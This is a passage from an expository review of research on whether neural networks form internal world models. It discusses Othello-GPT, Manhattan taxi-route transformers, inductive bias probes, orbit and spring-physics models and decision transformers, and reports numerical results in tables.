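The same tests gave a very different result for Othello-GPT:

| Othello training games | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid games with 10% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Championship | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Random | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The neurons of the network trained on random games seem to follow hundreds of local rules, and its scores suggest that such rules can still produce a nearly coherent world. The compression test is easier here in one respect, because most of the boards it uses must come from the opening. Vafa and colleagues looked for boards that two different games out of 1,000 had both reached, and random games diverge quickly. The sampled continuations still run to the end of the game.

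They also tested language models on seating puzzles with three people and three seats. Each puzzle gives statements such as "A is in seat 1", and the state is the set of arrangements that fit all the statements so far. Two lists of statements that leave the same arrangements possible should allow the same further statements.

| Language model | Solves complete puzzles | Compression | Distinction recall |
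|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (70B) | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 1.5 (72B) | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 1.5 (110B) | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

GPT-4 solved every complete puzzle, but when given two equivalent lists, it usually judged at least one statement differently. These are old models, and the researchers had to ask them in words whether a statement was possible. A wrong answer could therefore come from either a reasoning mistake or a failure to represent the state.

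### Inside the random-walk model

Beckmann and colleagues examined the largest random-walk model, which has 48 layers. They computed a direction for each intersection by averaging the activations over many visits and subtracting the average for the whole city. On new rides, they identified the taxi's position by finding the intersection whose average was closest to the current activations. At layer 18, this method was correct at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections.

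To find out whether the model uses these directions, they "teleported" the taxi:

1. Choose a destination D and two intersections, X and T, that are each one move from D but require different moves to get there.
2. Give the model a ride that ends at X.
3. At layer 11, subtract the direction for X and add the direction for T, each at 1.5 times its normal size.
4. Check whether the model's top prediction is now the move from T to D.

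The edit worked in more than half the scenes for 94.0% of the 4,202 intersections that could be tested this way. In a sample of 200 scenes, it worked 93% of the time. The model never chose the intended move without the edit, and chose it only 8% of the time when the edit used the directions of random intersections.

Teleportation shows that the model uses its position to choose a turn. Two further tests checked whether the model also represents the streets. In one, Beckmann and colleagues inserted the direction for an intersection, gave the model a move, and measured which intersection's signal grew most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6% of 8,934 streets and in the top five for 93.3%. This is direct evidence of causal content, since the model had to represent where the move leads.

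For the other test, the researchers trained one linear probe per compass direction to predict the next intersection from the model's activations during a ride. The probes were right 89.2% of the time at intersections they had left out of the training. The maps in Yang's permutation experiment failed on held-out states, but the task here was easier in one way, because the prediction only had to be closer to the right intersection than to any other.

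The model also keeps track of its current position as the ride proceeds. On rides of about 30 moves, removing position information from the earlier tokens cut the accuracy of reading the current intersection from 99.8% to 14.8%, while removing the directions for the earlier moves had little effect. The position is already readable at layer 18 on rides much longer than 18 moves, so the model can't be using one layer per move to update it. It must process several moves at once at some point.

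Finally, the model has what Beckmann and colleagues call a *goal compass*, a two-dimensional pattern whose angle gives the direction from the taxi to its destination. When they fixed the compass at a chosen bearing, the taxi travelled in that direction with a median error of 18.1°. When they removed it, over 99% of turns were still legal, but the taxi reached distant destinations only 23% of the time, down from 94%.

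### How a good map produces illegal turns

The model stores its 4,516 intersection directions in superposition. Most of their variation fits into 244 of the 1,600 available dimensions, and the average angle between a direction and its nearest neighbour is 48°. A strong signal for one intersection therefore partly activates others. If the signal for the correct intersection is weak and there is enough noise, a wrong intersection can have the strongest signal.

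Many of these mix-ups are harmless because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar directions. Beckmann and colleagues call this *affordance packing*. If the model confuses two corners that both allow only north and east, its next turn will still be legal. It can then use earlier positions to correct the mistake.

The protection fails most often when the model has driven a long way and still has far to go. Rides in the training data typically start nine moves from their destination, while the median for the map drawing was 32. Only 0.1% of positions on ordinary rides come after at least 60 moves with at least 20 still to go. Such positions made up 5.4% of the map test but accounted for 57% of its illegal turns.

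Beckmann and colleagues sorted the illegal turns by what was happening inside the model. They then removed the noise from the position signal, keeping the part for the true intersection, and measured how much of the probability of an illegal turn disappeared:

| Inside the model | Share of illegal turns | Illegal probability removed |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong intersection with a similar direction is strongest | 25% | 80% |
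| The true intersection is strongest, but weaker signals still promote an illegal turn | 24% | 90% |
| An unrelated intersection is strongest | 29% | 63% |
| A signal to give up is active, late in a long ride | 16% | 74% |

Most of the remaining cases were unlucky draws of turns with almost no probability.

In the last repair test, they added the direction for the true intersection at layer 11 after every move:

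| Test | Normal model | With the true position added |
|---|---|---|
| Map test: rides with no illegal turn | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Detours: rides that reach the destination | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Compression | 0.524 | 0.691 |

The repair gives the model a clear signal of its position at each intersection. The model can drive better with that signal, which supports the diagnosis that it loses track of its position. But each intersection's direction already promotes the turns that are legal there, so the repair also supplies a list of legal turns. It doesn't show that the model has learned where the streets lead, and the separate street tests are better evidence for that. The repaired model still failed on 28% of the detour rides, so either a stronger edit would have helped more or losing track of its position isn't the model's only problem.

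### What the compression score measures

The compression test is supposed to detect when a network represents one state as two. Beckmann and colleagues checked 146 pairs of routes and found that the model's activations identified the correct shared intersection after both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the test.

They then kept 60 pairs of 12-move routes fixed and changed only the destination:

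| Moves to the destination | Compression | Illegal turns per 1,000 moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 0.983 | 0.06 |
| 5–11 | 1.000 | 0.10 |
| 12–20 | 0.933 | 0.11 |
| 21–30 | 0.817 | 0.27 |
| 31–45 | 0.700 | 1.18 |
| 46–60 | 0.400 | 4.45 |
| 61–99 | 0.167 | 9.18 |

Both routes still led to the same decoded intersection in 99.8% of cases, so the fall comes from errors the model makes later in the continuations, not from a wrong starting position. Vafa and colleagues drew intersections and destinations uniformly from the whole city, so their average includes many long rides of a kind that was rare in training.

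A high compression score can also be misleading, because a model can predict the same wrong continuations for two different histories. After 200 training updates, a smaller random-walk model scored 0.404 on compression, although only 1.8% of its rides avoided an illegal turn.

One alternative is to apply the idea to activations. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) compares the sets of neurons that two histories switch on, and defines distinction as

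1 − (neurons active in both) / (neurons active in either)

Two histories should share most of their active neurons if they lead to the same state, but not otherwise. By this measure, transformers that wrote out their intermediate steps did recover the automaton.

None of this overturns the formal verdict of Vafa and colleagues. Their definition requires a model to produce the right continuations of every length, and the random-walk model doesn't. Beckmann and colleagues refute the further inference that incoherent routes imply an incoherent internal map. The distinction may not matter much to someone who needs directions, since a model with a perfect map can still give wrong ones. It matters a great deal for repairing the model or extracting a street map from it.

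The definition may also be too strict. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) points out that no method can guarantee learning an automaton's exact rules from examples alone. The paper tests only whether a network is *sound*, meaning that its chosen move is always legal. This test requires no probability threshold. Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 chess models and tested each against an opponent that looked for the legal move most likely to provoke an illegal reply.

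None of the models was sound. Those trained on the largest datasets made legal moves at least 99.75% of the time on ordinary test games. Yet the opponent forced an illegal move in 97.2% of games against a network trained on 10 million random games. Playing the moves to which the network gave the lowest probability, as in the adversarial taxi detours, forced an illegal move in only 51.6% of games, fewer than random play did. The taxi detours may therefore be a fairly easy test.

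Many of the chess models also became extremely unreliable once games ran longer than any in their training data, much as the taxi model did late in long rides. Balogh and Jelasity take this as a sign that the models don't use a representation of the board that is independent of game length. The taxi results suggest that a network may instead have such a representation but fail to keep it accurate. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would need to examine the chess models' internal representations during these long games.

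### Models trained on shortest routes

The case for a good internal map applies only to the random-walk models. Beckmann and colleagues ran the same tests on the other two models from the 2024 study:

| Test | Shortest routes | Noisy shortest routes | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections read correctly at least 90% of the time | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Intersections where teleportation usually works | 14.9% | 16.9% | 94.0% |
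| Next intersection read correctly by the street probes | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
| Intersections whose direction gives exactly the legal turns | 18.1% | 22.3% | 99.4% |
| Median error when steering the goal compass | 25.8° | 23.2° | 18.1° |
| Detour rides that reach the destination | 0.0% | 0.2% | 63.1% |

The compass is nearly equally good in all three models, but the first two have little else that resembles a map. Their score of 18.1% is poor, since always guessing the most common set of legal turns would be right for 9.6% of intersections. The sceptical verdict is therefore largely correct for these models.

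The choice of decoder makes the shortest-path model look somewhat worse than it is. In a separate check, the averaging method identified the model's current intersection 53.9% of the time, while a trained linear probe identified it 92.3% of the time, close to the figure in the original study. So the model encodes its position but seems to make limited use of it. Edits along the probe's directions changed the next move as intended only 20.5% of the time, and edits along the averaged directions only 35.5%.

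It isn't clear that more training would have helped. The model for noisy shortest routes has the same architecture as the large random-walk model and processed more tokens during training (about 8.4 billion against 4.7 billion, counting repeats), though it saw fewer distinct routes. The more likely cause is that efficient routes, like expert games, use only some of the legal moves, so a model may be able to predict them from just the general direction of travel and some familiar stretches of road.

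Smaller experiments gave similar results. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on 4 × 4 grids whose squares had new names in every sequence, so the models had to infer each map from the walk they were given. A network trained to continue random walks learned to encode the squares' coordinates. From layer 8 onward, it could complete loops even after the researchers erased the earlier direction tokens. In its last layers, it also grouped squares by their available moves, much like the taxi model.

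A network trained to find shortest paths depended on the direction tokens in every layer. It solved every problem of the kind it was trained on, but only 3.6% of those that required crossing a 5 × 5 grid. Further training with random walks as context made it more flexible but did not remove its dependence on the direction tokens. The two tasks also differed in which tokens counted in the loss, among other things, so the choice of routes may not explain the whole difference.

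*A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (Emami, Qiang and Graf, 2026) found a similar advantage for random walks in language models trained to write plans. Training on random walks that covered more of the possible states generally led to better recovery of the rules than training on optimal plans. Some models also separated valid from invalid actions in their activations but not in their output probabilities. As with the taxis, testing only the outputs would have missed what the model represented.

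### Training a network to predict its own next state

Another way to get a more coherent map is to change the training objective. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, add a small second network during training. It receives the transformer's final activations after one token, hₜ, together with the next token, xₜ₊₁, and must predict the transformer's next activations:

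ĥₜ₊₁ = p(hₜ, xₜ₊₁)

The total loss has three parts:

loss = next-token loss + λ₁ × distance(ĥₜ₊₁, hₜ₊₁) + λ₂ × KL

KL measures how much the next-token probabilities computed from ĥₜ₊₁ differ from those computed from hₜ₊₁, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of each part. For the taxi models, the small network had to continue its predictions for eight steps.

Ordinary training doesn't require a transformer to summarise the past, because attention can always look up an earlier token. The small network has no access to earlier tokens, so it can succeed only if hₜ contains the necessary information. Teoh and colleagues prove that if the next token and the next activations are both predicted perfectly, hₜ must be a belief state, meaning it contains everything in the history that matters for the future.

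They trained several models on the Manhattan random walks. One of them learned to predict several future tokens at once, which also encourages looking ahead but doesn't involve predicting activations:

| Training objective | Valid routes | Compression | Valid routes with 75% random detours | Effective dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 97.0% | 0.65 | 85% | 160.1 |
| Several future tokens | 98.1% | 0.64 | 95% | 57.7 |
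| Next token and next activations | 98.7% | 0.71 | 95% | 52.7 |

The last column shows the estimated number of dimensions the activations use. The new objective scored best or tied for best on every measure, and its reconstructed map had fewer false streets, most of them short. But it improved the model's routes only modestly, and predicting several tokens worked equally well for detours. Ordinary training already reached a compression score of 0.65, compared with 0.50 in the original study, perhaps because Teoh and colleagues went through the data six times instead of once.

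Beckmann and colleagues tested the released models and found an even smaller difference in compression, 0.556 against 0.523. The clearest improvement was in following the streets. Linear probes could predict the next intersection 94.8% of the time, compared with 81.9% after ordinary training, and the model lost track of its position less than half as often, as one would expect from training a network to predict where each move leads. The ordinary model did better on the test that inserted an intersection and then a move, but Beckmann and colleagues consider that test less reliable because it gives the model only one earlier position instead of the several it normally uses.

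Another experiment suggests that the small network can learn a more general rule than the transformer does. Teoh and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to track reorderings of five objects over 12 steps. The transformer failed on longer sequences, as we would expect with only two layers. The small network took only its first state from the transformer, then updated that state by itself, one token at a time, and was over 95% accurate on sequences of 36 steps.

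## Whether the knowledge carries over to new tasks: orbits, oscillators and lattices

The tests so far have stayed close to next-token prediction, each network's original task, but the sixth premise concerns other tasks. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, and this was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation gives the same ellipses, but it also gives the force on a planet, the fall of a stone and the tides. Someone who knows the law needs very little new data to work these out, but someone who knows only the ellipses must learn each one separately.

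In their 2025 orbit study, Vafa and colleagues tested for this difference by giving a trained network a few examples of a new task and checking whether it generalised as someone with the right world model would.

### The inductive bias probe

A few examples always fit many different rules, so any learning method has to favour some rules over others. These preferences are its *inductive bias*. A network that has learned a particular world model should favour rules that depend only on the state of that world. The *inductive bias probe* tests this by *fine-tuning* the network, which means training it further on a new task:

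1. Choose a world model, which assigns a state φ(x) to every input x.
2. Invent a task by tossing a coin for each state to label it 0 or 1. Inputs that lead to the same state get the same label.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 labelled inputs.
4. Let the copy label other inputs.
5. Repeat with 100 different tasks, then compare the labels that pairs of inputs received.

The probe doesn't measure accuracy, because the label of a state that never appeared in the examples could be either 0 or 1. It measures consistency. If m(x) is the label that a fine-tuned copy gives to x, the two scores are

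R-IB = P( m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′) )

D-IB = 1 − P( m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) )

R-IB measures how far the network *respects* states by treating inputs with the same state alike. D-IB measures how far it *distinguishes* different states. Both are probabilities averaged over tasks and pairs of inputs.

Take four walks from A in the six-square world. Two end on E and two end on C. Suppose a network gives them these labels in four tasks:

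| True labels | right, down (E) | down, right (E) | right, right (C) | right, right, down, up (C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E = 0, C = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E = 0, C = 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| E = 1, C = 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E = 1, C = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The network treats "down, right" as if it ended on C. The two walks to E get the same label in two of the four tasks, and the two walks to C get the same label in all four, so R-IB is 6/8 = 0.75. Of the four pairs of walks with different endings, the two that include "right, down" get the same label half the time, and the two that include "down, right" always do. The average agreement is 0.75, so D-IB is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25.

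A perfect network would have an R-IB of 1 but a D-IB of 0.5, because the coin gives two squares the same label half the time. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. As with compression and distinction in the taxi tests, neither score is enough by itself.

When the outputs are continuous, the probe compares the network with an *oracle*, a simple model that receives the true state. If the oracle makes similar predictions for two inputs, the network should too.

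### Orbits without a law of gravity

The orbit network has 109 million parameters and learned from 10 million simulated solar systems, or about 20 billion tokens. Its mean squared error in predicting positions was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a baseline that repeats the planet's last position, and still about 1,000 times smaller when it predicted 100 steps ahead.

Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network on 100 small tasks whose answers were linear functions of the Newtonian state (masses, relative positions and relative velocities). It often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar states.

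They then tested it on gravitational force, whose magnitude is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ is the planet's mass, m₂ the sun's, r the distance between them and G a constant. They first fine-tuned the network on the orbits of our own eight planets, giving it the true force at 1% of the points. Its predictions for the other points were poor. For a larger test, they fine-tuned it on the size of the force in about 9,000 systems with one planet each. They then used *symbolic regression*, a program that searches for a short formula to fit a set of numbers, on five samples of the network's predictions:

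| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

The oracle here predicted each force from the two training examples with the most similar states. Symbolic regression on its predictions recovered Newton's law in all five samples, so the data and the search program were good enough to find the law.

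Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample, but the formulas are better evidence that it has no simple law. All five samples came from the same fine-tuned network, and the search program returns a formula even when none fits well. Three of the formulas don't include the distance. The second formula is nearly constant because m₁ never exceeded 0.001 in the simulations.

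Vafa and colleagues also tested three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's full orbit and the size of the force at ten of its 450 points, and had to predict the force at the others. Most of the predictions were poor. The models' training data certainly covered Newton's law, but the prompt didn't label the numbers as forces, so the models may have failed to recognise that the law applied.

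### Corridors and Othello boards

The same study applied the probe to a corridor of two to five squares, in which an agent steps left or right or stays where it is, and to Othello. It compared transformers with several recurrent networks, including LSTMs and the newer Mamba-2. After training on random corridor walks, every network's top prediction was legal 100% of the time. In Othello the figure was at least 99%. These are some of the probe's results, with five squares in the corridor:

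| Network | Corridor: respects | Corridor: distinguishes | Othello: respects | Othello: distinguishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained on moves | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, trained on moves | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba-2, trained on moves | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

The untrained transformer started the coin-toss tasks with random weights. In the corridor, the trained transformer did worse than every recurrent network, which fits the earlier finding that transformers are weaker at tracking states. In Othello, training on millions of games seems to have made the transformer worse.

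But on more natural tasks about the board, the trained transformer was clearly better:

| New task | Untrained transformer | Trained transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Are there more black or white discs? | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Does Black have more discs in the top or bottom half? | 85.5% | 96.5% |
| Which way does the balance along the edge go? | 96.7% | 99.6% |

The difference probably arises because the coin-toss tasks label each board without regard to how similar boards are labelled. If a network represented all 64 squares perfectly and learned a new task by giving each square a weight, it would usually give the same label to two boards that differ by one disc. Its D-IB would then be low despite its perfect representation. The Othello test is especially prone to this problem because its inputs are 210 ten-move openings that play the same moves in different orders, so many of the boards are alike.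 Counting discs, by contrast, favours a network that gives similar boards similar answers.

Vafa and colleagues report that networks with a better inductive bias did better on the three natural tasks. They combine the two scores into one ratio, R-IB / (1 − D-IB), and give its correlations with accuracy as 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96, without signs. Recalculating these from the published scores of all ten networks, trained and untrained, gives the same sizes but with minus signs, so networks with higher ratios tended to be less accurate. One untrained recurrent network with an extreme ratio accounts for much of the largest correlation, but all three remain negative without it. In Othello, the probe's scores are therefore a poor guide to how well a network will transfer.

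### Grouping states by their legal moves

A network that doesn't generalise by the true state may generalise by something coarser. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned networks to write out the whole Othello board, and found that many of the networks' incorrect boards had exactly the same legal moves as the true boards. The networks were recovering enough of the board to work out the legal next moves.

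To measure this, they split D-IB into two parts, one for pairs of different states with the same legal moves and one for pairs with different legal moves. In Othello, the transformer scored 0.46 on the first kind of pair and 0.63 on the second. In the corridor, the scores were 0.63 and 0.71. The other networks showed the same pattern.

The distance between squares could also explain the corridor result. The three middle squares all allow the same moves, but they are also close together. They are on average 1.3 steps apart, while pairs of squares with different legal moves are on average 2.3 steps apart. A network that treated nearby squares as similar would therefore show the same gap, even if it ignored legal moves.

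There is more direct evidence for Othello. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, retrained an Othello transformer and split every training update into three parts:

- The *direct* part comes from predicting the next move at the current position in the game.
- The *pre-cached* part comes from later positions, which can use attention to look up what the network computed here.
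- The *shared* part comes from the network using the same weights at every position, so that improvements elsewhere also change the computation here.

They then measured how much each part had helped the network represent each square. For squares that affect the next legal moves, the direct part helped. For the others, its effect was indistinguishable from zero, but the pre-cached and shared parts still helped. Linear probes could read these other squares too, but less accurately than the first group, and the gap widened in deeper layers.

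The network learns about squares that don't matter yet, but training puts less pressure on it to represent them well. A model can favor legal moves and still have a detailed map, as Beckmann and colleagues showed with the taxi model's affordance packing.

### What fine-tuning destroys

Fine-tuning changes the network that it is supposed to test. A network might represent forces after its original training and lose that representation while learning the new task. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, checked this by repeating the orbit experiment with a transformer of the same size. They compared fine-tuning with a linear probe that left the network's weights alone, on 50 test sets outside the training distribution:

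| Method | Correlation with the true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw input | 0.45 | 65% |
| Linear probe on the unchanged network | 0.91 | 25% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 | 45% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 82% |

After full fine-tuning, the deeper layers' activations hardly resembled the originals. The neurons whose weights changed most became less closely related to the planet's speed and distance, but not to mass. Internò and colleagues also point out that the star had the same mass in every system in the fine-tuning data, so training put little pressure on the network to preserve a general method.

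The probe's success is evidence that the original network held information about forces that a linear function couldn't read from the positions. It doesn't show that the network used this information to predict orbits, since the researchers didn't edit that information in the network. With an average error of 25%, the probe's output is also far from following an exact law. Symbolic regression on that output found a 1/r² term, along with other terms that Internò and colleagues treat as noise.

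The narrow data can't explain every failure in the original study. The force-vector test used only our solar system, but Vafa and colleagues describe the larger test as covering thousands of systems with different stars. Knowledge that disappears during fine-tuning also isn't much use to anyone who plans to adapt a network that way. The probe measures this practical kind of transfer quite directly, but it is less suited to finding out what the network represented before fine-tuning.

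Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it was. Internò and colleagues tested several other kinds of network on a simulated supernova, and all of them predicted it badly. A linear probe for the gas's total energy had an average error of about 140%. Full fine-tuning cut this to 18%, presumably because the network learned the task from the new examples. A good score after fine-tuning therefore means little without an untrained network for comparison.

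### Whether predicting orbits requires forces

Another objection is that the orbit network had no need to learn about forces. By Newton's second law, the planet's acceleration is

F / m₁ = G m₂ / r²

so the planet's own mass cancels out. A light planet and a slightly heavier one follow practically the same orbit, and the positions reveal almost nothing about m₁. The force, however, is proportional to m₁. In the larger test, the oracle received m₁ as an input, but the network could at best infer it from the two force values that the researchers had revealed for each test orbit.

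Vafa and colleagues ran two experiments that avoid most of this problem. In the solar-system test, they scaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1, which removes the mass, but the predictions were still poor. They trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies visibly move and the ratio of their masses can be worked out from the positions. For that network, symbolic regression gave m₁/eʳ. The missing mass makes the larger test unfair, but it doesn't account for all the failures.

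A network could still predict orbits without computing even the acceleration. Kepler's ellipses also describe these orbits correctly, so a network could fit an ellipse to the earlier positions and continue it accurately. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their probe requires someone to choose a world model in advance. A low score for Newtonian mechanics therefore doesn't mean that the network has no world model.

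### From ellipses to forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for both models and found that the training set-up largely determines which one a transformer learns. They first examined how the original network represented position. Each coordinate was divided into 7,000 bins, and each bin had its own token with a vector that started out random. The network therefore had to learn from the data that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. After training, a linear probe could recover the coordinates from these vectors with an R² of only about 0.86, and a circular orbit appeared as four fuzzy clouds.

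In smaller experiments with sine waves, the quality of this map followed the formula

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of bins therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. With 7,000 bins, adding more data eventually brought little improvement.

The poor map doesn't seem to prevent the network from computing forces, although Liu and colleagues think it does. The original network predicted positions very precisely, so its later layers must have distinguished nearby bins. Internò and colleagues could also read forces from a deep layer of a similar network.

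The alternative to bins is to give the network the coordinates as numbers and train it to output numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that it worked less well. Liu and colleagues traced the problem to small errors that build up when the network uses its own predictions as input, sometimes until the planet falls into the sun. Their remedy was to add random noise to the earlier positions during training:

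loss = Σᵢ ‖rᵢ₊₁ − f(rᵢ + σεᵢ, …, r₀ + σε₀)‖²

Here rᵢ is the position at step i, f is the network, the ε terms are random and σ sets the amount of noise. The network must predict the correct next position from slightly wrong earlier ones, so it learns to correct errors. A σ of about 0.1 worked best. With the noise tuned, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than bins at every amount of training data.

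These changes led to accurate predictions, but the network still learned ellipses. The change that led to forces was to shorten its context. By Newton's law, a planet's last two positions are enough to predict the next one. Liu and colleagues therefore compared networks that could see 2 positions with networks that could see 100. These are the R² values of linear probes:

| What the probe reads | 2 positions | 100 positions |
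|---|---|---|
| Gravitational force | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Size, shape and orientation of the ellipse | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

At intermediate lengths, the network shifted gradually from one model to the other.

The force result is partly built into the set-up. Over a short time step Δt, a planet's acceleration is roughly

(next position − 2 × current position + previous position) / Δt²

A network that predicts well from two positions has all three of these quantities, so a linear probe could find the force even if the network never computed it separately. All the planets also orbited the same star, so the force per unit of mass depended only on position. Liu and colleagues didn't edit the representations of forces or ellipses. They also didn't repeat the transfer tests, so whether the "Newtonian" network would learn new tasks about forces more quickly is still unknown.

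*From Kepler to Newton*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, weakens the case for blaming transformers as such. Its plain-language summary emphasises suitable assumptions rather than more data or larger models. But choosing a context of two positions relies on a fact about Newton's law that a scientist studying an unknown system wouldn't have. The training objective doesn't favour a Newtonian model either. The networks with longer contexts made better long-range predictions, probably because fitting an ellipse to many points averages out the errors in each.

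### How small transformers predict a spring

Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, took a different approach. They tested several possible methods against one another and looked at how the network does its original task. Their world was a weight on a spring, which obeys

x″ + 2γx′ + ω²x = 0

where x is the weight's position, γ is the damping (friction) and ω sets how fast the spring oscillates. The network received a series of positions and velocities and had to predict the next pair. Each series had its own spring and time step, so the network had to infer these from the earlier values.

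The researchers considered three standard numerical methods. A *multistep* method combines rates of change from several earlier steps. A *Taylor expansion* uses increasingly high derivatives at the latest step. The *matrix exponential* multiplies the latest position and velocity by a 2 × 2 matrix, which gives the exact answer. Without damping, it is

```
next x = cos(ωΔt) · x  +  (sin(ωΔt)/ω) · v
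next v = −ω sin(ωΔt) · x  +  cos(ωΔt) · v
```

where v is the velocity. For example, if ω = 1 and the time step is a quarter of an oscillation, the cosines are 0 and the sines are 1. A weight at rest at x = 1 then moves to x = 0 with a velocity of −1.

Each method relies on a quantity that is in neither the input nor the output, such as this matrix. Kantamneni and colleagues set four criteria for concluding that a network uses a method:

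1. A probe can read the quantity from the activations.
2. Networks that represent the quantity better also predict better.
3. The quantity explains most of the variation in some layer's activations.
4. Changing the quantity in the activations changes the output as the method requires.

They trained 25 small transformers, with one to five layers, on springs without damping:

| Criterion | Multistep | Taylor expansion | Matrix exponential |
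|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Best R² of the probe | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| 2. Correlation with performance | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| 3. Largest share of variation explained | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| 4. Networks that beat guessing after the edit | 44% | 44% | 72% |

For the last row, the researchers replaced a layer's activations with a reconstruction from the quantity alone. With the matrix exponential, 18 of the 25 networks still predicted better than a baseline that always predicts the average, and their errors were typically about ten times smaller than with the other methods. When the researchers rebuilt the activations with a different time step or frequency, the predictions changed as if the spring had changed. This is the strongest evidence that the networks use something like this matrix.

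The other two methods probably score as well as they do because their quantities are closely related to the matrix. When Kantamneni and colleagues generated artificial activations from the matrix alone, the other methods got similar scores on the first and third criteria. The other two methods are also accurate only for short time steps, and the spring's steps could be as long as a full oscillation.

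The comparison can't exclude methods that nobody thought of. Without damping, the next position is also exactly

2 cos(ωΔt) × current position − previous position

This rule uses two earlier positions and no velocity, but it depends on cos(ωΔt), which is one of the matrix's entries. A network that used the rule might pass some of the same tests. Because the matrix gives the exact next state for any starting point, a network that predicts correctly from the latest state alone has to apply the same matrix in some form.

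The evidence was much weaker with damping. The probe's best R² for the matrix exponential fell to 0.54, barely ahead of the multistep method, and the matrix explained at most 16% of the variation in a layer. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that the networks may use a method other than those tested, or that damped springs need less precision because they soon come to rest.

Yet the damped springs also gave the most striking example of transfer. A network trained only on springs that oscillate before settling could predict heavily damped springs, which return to rest without oscillating. The two kinds of motion have very different curves but obey the same equation, so a network that had only learned the shape of the first would probably fail on the second. In both cases, though, the next state is a fixed linear function of the current one, so a network could succeed by fitting that function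 to the values it has just seen, without representing damping or frequency separately.

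## Decision transformers in grid worlds

Unlike Othello-GPT, a decision transformer usually receives the current state, and its loss covers only actions, so it may not need to represent what an action leads to. Suppose the left door in a corridor leads to a red room and the right door to a blue one, and both rooms offer the same rewards. The loss doesn't favour learning which door leads to which room, because the next state token will show the room anyway.

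We can write down what a perfectly trained decision transformer would compute. If s is the state, a an action and R the return-to-go, Bayes' rule gives

P(a | s, R) = π(a | s) × P(R | s, a) / P(R | s)

where π(a | s) is how often the recorded player chose that action in that state. The output therefore combines the player's habits with the effect of each action on the return. The probability of each next state, P(s′ | s, a), doesn't appear separately, because P(R | s, a) averages over everything that could happen after the action.

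Chen and colleagues call their architecture "fundamentally model-free" and did not use it to learn the dynamics explicitly. Ni, Ni and colleagues (2026) point out in *DT-JEPA* that very different futures can have the same return, so a return-to-go gives little information about the states ahead. They add a second term to the training loss that trains the network to predict a compressed representation of the next several steps. Their network scored higher than ordinary decision transformers on simulated robot bodies, but this doesn't show that ordinary decision transformers lack such a representation.

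Good evidence of a world model would therefore concern something the current input doesn't show, such as an object the agent saw earlier or the square an action would lead to. One task in the original study, Key-to-Door, had a hidden fact of this kind. An agent starts in a room with a key, passes through an empty room and ends in a room with a door. It gets a reward at the door only if it picked up the key. After training on 10,000 random walks, Chen and colleagues' decision transformer succeeded 94.6% of the time, but a network that imitated only the successful walks did just as well (95.1%). The task doesn't require an agent to remember whether it has the key, because it can succeed by always picking up the key and then heading for the door.

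A variant that also predicted the return is more informative. Its predicted chance of a reward changed with events during the episode, so it must have used information about the key after leaving the first room. In one successful episode, it attended most to the steps around picking up the key and reaching the door. Chen and colleagues didn't test what the network did with that information.

### A one-layer network among moving obstacles

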